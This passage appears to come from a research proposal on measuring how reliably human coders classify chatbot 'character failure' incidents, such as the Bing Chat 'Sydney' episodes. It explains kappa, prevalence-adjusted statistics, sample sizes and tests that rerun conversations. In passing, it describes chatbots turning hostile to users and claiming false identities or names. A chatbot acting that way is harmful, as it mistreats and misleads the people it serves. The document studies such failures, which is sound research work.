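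After training, the coders would work alone, using articles with the headlines and loaded words removed. They would not discuss any case until everyone had submitted their codes.

### The same incident as a report and as a transcript

Twelve coders would be enough. For half the conversations, six of them would see the report and the other six the transcript, and for the other half they would swap. Nobody would see both versions of the same conversation. If three people coded each version, each coder would code 150 conversations.

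Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, list ambiguity and impossibility among five sources of annotation problems, along with error, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Comparing the two versions helps to tell an ambiguous rule from a judgement that the evidence makes impossible:

- If coders disagree with both versions, the definition is probably unclear.
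- If they agree only with the transcript, the reports lack evidence, and rewriting the codebook won't supply it.
- If they agree only with the report, the journalist may have done the interpreting for them.
- If they agree with both versions but give different codes, the reports are misleading everyone in the same way. Roose's column could do this with the origin of the name Sydney.

Coders working from reports will often answer "not determinable". Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of harm to the individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents, and the markers require more detail than that. When two coders both answer "not determinable", they agree that the report lacks the necessary detail, but this doesn't show that they would judge the chatbot the same way. The organisers should therefore calculate agreement twice, first counting "not determinable" as an answer and then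 using only the cases where both coders answered yes or no.

### Why rare markers need their own arithmetic

In an invented example, two coders check 500 incidents for a rare marker and 100 for a common one, and disagree on 14 in each set.

| | Rare marker, 500 incidents | Common marker, 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 12 | 43 |
| Only coder A says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only coder B says yes | 8 | 8 |
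| Both say no | 474 | 43 |

For the rare marker, coder A says yes 18 times (3.6 per cent) and coder B 20 times (4 per cent), so

observed agreement = (12 + 474) / 500 = 0.972

chance agreement = 0.036 × 0.04 + 0.964 × 0.96 ≈ 0.927

κ = (0.972 − 0.927) / (1 − 0.927) ≈ 0.62

For the common marker, the coders say yes 49 and 51 times:

observed agreement = (43 + 43) / 100 = 0.86

chance agreement = 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50

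κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.72

Raw agreement is higher for the rare marker, but kappa is lower. Two people who nearly always say no will agree most of the time whether or not they can recognise the marker. Agreement on positive cases shows the difficulty more directly:

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)

This is 24 / 38 ≈ 0.63 for the rare marker and 86 / 100 = 0.86 for the common one.

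In a study by Popchanovska and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 300 records of responses to AI incidents, using 32 categories. Both applied "conflict of interest protections" to one record, and neither applied it to 290. One annotator alone applied it to two records, and the other alone applied it to seven. They agreed on 97 per cent of the records, but kappa was 0.17. If both had applied the category to one of those seven, kappa would have been 0.32.

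Kappa pooled over all 32 categories was 0.76, which obscures the low kappas of some rare categories. The trial should therefore report kappa for each marker separately. Rare categories don't always have a low kappa, however. Both annotators assigned "environmental impact management" to the same ten records and no others, for a kappa of 1.

### Choosing a statistic before seeing the results

Some statisticians think kappa is unfairly low when a category is rare. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes the dispute. Gwet objects to estimating chance agreement from all the ratings, as if coders had made them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is naturally hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike.

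Two alternatives to kappa correct for chance agreement differently. PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at one half, and Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. For the rare marker in the example, PABAK is 0.94 and AC1 is 0.97, compared with a kappa of 0.62.

Coders could get high scores like those without reading the transcripts. If each said yes at random to 3.8 per cent of them, they would agree on about 92.7 per cent, which gives a PABAK of 0.85 and an AC1 of 0.92 but a kappa of about zero. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out this property of PABAK and AC1 in *Multi-Label Agreement* and recommend choosing the main statistic in advance, with at least one other as a check.

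The trial's main figures should be alpha and positive agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single overall figure isn't enough. Two vets checked dogs' left eyes for defects that would rule out breeding and agreed on 88 per cent of the eyes, but their agreement on the rare and important verdict, "do not breed", was only 22 per cent.

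The organisers should also publish how often each coder says yes. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians read 20 heart traces and reach a kappa of 0.45. One of them calls far more traces abnormal than the others, and without that person kappa is 0.75. A low kappa in the chatbot trial could also come from one coder who treats every "I feel" as an identity claim.

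### How many positive cases are enough?

The kappa of 0.62 in the rare example has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.80, so agreement could be poor or good. The interval for the common marker is narrower, at 0.58 to 0.86, even though it comes from a fifth as many incidents. The rare marker's interval is wider because it has too few positive cases.

For two coders who say yes equally often, a standard approximation for the number of incidents needed is

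N = (1 − κ) × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2p(1 − p))] / SE²

Here p is the share of positive cases and SE is the standard error, which is about 0.051 for an interval 0.2 wide. With κ = 0.7 and p = 0.3, N is 236. *The accuracy of recording malaria rapid diagnostic test (RDT) results*, a study in Benin, uses the same planning figure for the same target precision. If only 4 per cent of incidents are positive, N rises to about 1,350.

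The larger sample would contain about 54 positive cases and the smaller one about 71. A useful estimate therefore needs about 50 to 70 positive cases for each marker, however rare the marker is. With random sampling, coders would have to read more than a thousand negative cases to find that many. The 300 conversations in the trial should be selected so that each marker appears in about 30 per cent of them, which is possible because one conversation can show several markers.

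Without precautions, a trial may fail to measure how well coders agree on rare codes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports a median alpha of 0.76 for codes applied to conversations with AI companions, but it could estimate alpha for only 36 of its 49 codes, so the median excludes the other 13.

Adding positive cases makes coders' agreement look better than it would be in everyday use. Suppose each coder recognises 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly says yes to 2 per cent of the rest, with independent mistakes. Their kappa would be 0.80 if 30 per cent of conversations were positive, but 0.42 if only 2 per cent were. The organisers should count the incidents they leave out, so that they can weight the results to match the databases' normal mix and report both the unweighted and weighted figures.

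The intervals also need to allow for related cases. Kowalska and colleagues note that treating two eyes of one dog as independent makes results look more precise than they are. The same applies to two conversations with one product in the same week, which may share a model and hidden instructions.

### Agreement is not validity

Coders would probably reach a kappa close to 1 if they recorded whether each transcript contained the word "Sydney". This measure would be reliable but not valid, because the word alone doesn't show whether a chatbot has changed character. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption or misread an instruction in the same way.

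In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two panels of people rated the same material. Each panel's ratings were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, but an AI judge's scores matched one panel's ratings well and were unrelated to the other's. At least one panel was presumably measuring something other than what the researchers wanted, and its consistency did not reveal this.

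A trial can measure how often coders agree with each other separately from how often they match a reference answer. Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors up to two written cases each, drawn at random from nine, and compared their diagnoses with each other and with a reference diagnosis. Agreement between doctors, measured by alpha, was 0.48, and 66 per cent of diagnoses matched the reference. They matched it 94 per cent of the time for bipolar disorder but 37 per cent for one case of schizophrenia.

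Senior psychiatrists reached the reference diagnoses by consensus, and Boberg and colleagues describe them as points of comparison, not a definitive truth. A consensus among chatbot experts would be a weaker reference, because the experts would be applying the same untested definitions as the coders. The markers need checks that depend less on how people read the transcript.

### Checks outside the codebook

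With the deployer's help, or with an open-weight model, researchers could continue a copy of a coded conversation from where the record ends. This requires the same model and hidden instructions, so it can no longer be done for the February 2023 version of Bing Chat. The people judging the new replies should not know the original codes.

The simplest check is to ask each copy a neutral question about who is speaking, as Fraile Navarro did with the agent called Paul. If the coders have identified real changes of speaker, the chatbot should give the wrong identity more often in copies of those conversations than in copies of near-misses. This is a more independent test of the hostility and persistence markers than of identity claims and names, for which it partly tests whether the same behaviour continues.

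Researchers could also start fresh conversations with the same opening request and see whether the behaviour returns. Its absence would not prove the original code wrong, so it would be useful to compare the fresh conversations with the continued copies. A failure that depends on the accumulated text should return more often in the copies, while a one-off output should seldom return in either.

The number of incidents matters more here than the number of reruns, because rerunning one incident a hundred times would mostly give a precise recurrence rate for that incident. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between recurrence rates of 30 and 10 per cent, researchers would need about 62 incidents in each group.

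A further check is whether the categories respond to different repairs. Researchers could restate the assigned character in some copies and insert an unrelated exchange of the same length in others. The unrelated exchange is necessary because Ding and colleagues found that one could sometimes work as well as a reminder of the assistant's character. For each category, the benefit of the reminder is the share of copies it returns to normal minus the share that the unrelated exchange returns to normal. The prediction is then

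benefit for coded departures − benefit for other harmful outputs > 0

If the difference is close to zero, the departure code may still describe the incident accurately, but it doesn't help anyone choose this repair.

### What would count for and against each marker

The organisers should publish their pass marks before coding starts. *The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM‐5 and ICD‐11* similarly required the lower confidence limit for kappa to be at least 0.4. The chatbot trial could use Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67.

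With two coders and 300 conversations, 30 per cent of them positive, an agreement estimate of about 0.75 or more would put the whole interval above the threshold. An estimate of 0.56 or less would put it entirely below, and the marker would fail. Anything in between would be inconclusive. Three coders would narrow the intervals somewhat.

A marker would also have to pass a test of its own:

| Marker | Result in its favour | Result against it |
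|---|---|---|
| Persistence | After a neutral message, the stance continues more often in conversations coded "present" than in those coded "absent" | The stance continues equally often in both, or coders can't agree on which turns the user invited |
| Identity claim | Copies of conversations with a coded claim more often give the wrong identity when asked | They do so no more often than other copies, or coders agree only on claims to a body or a career |
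| Alternate name | Knowing about the name improves predictions that already use identity claims | The name adds nothing, so the codebook should merge the two markers |
| Hostility towards the user | Copies of hostile conversations give the wrong identity more often than copies of other harmful ones | They do so equally often |

If coders agreed on which outputs claim a body but not on which claim feelings, the codebook could keep the first marker and drop the second. Hostility seems the marker most likely to be coded consistently but fail to distinguish character failures from isolated harmful outputs, because a chatbot can insult people without taking on a different character. If so, a database should keep recording hostility as a harm but stop treating it as evidence of a character failure.
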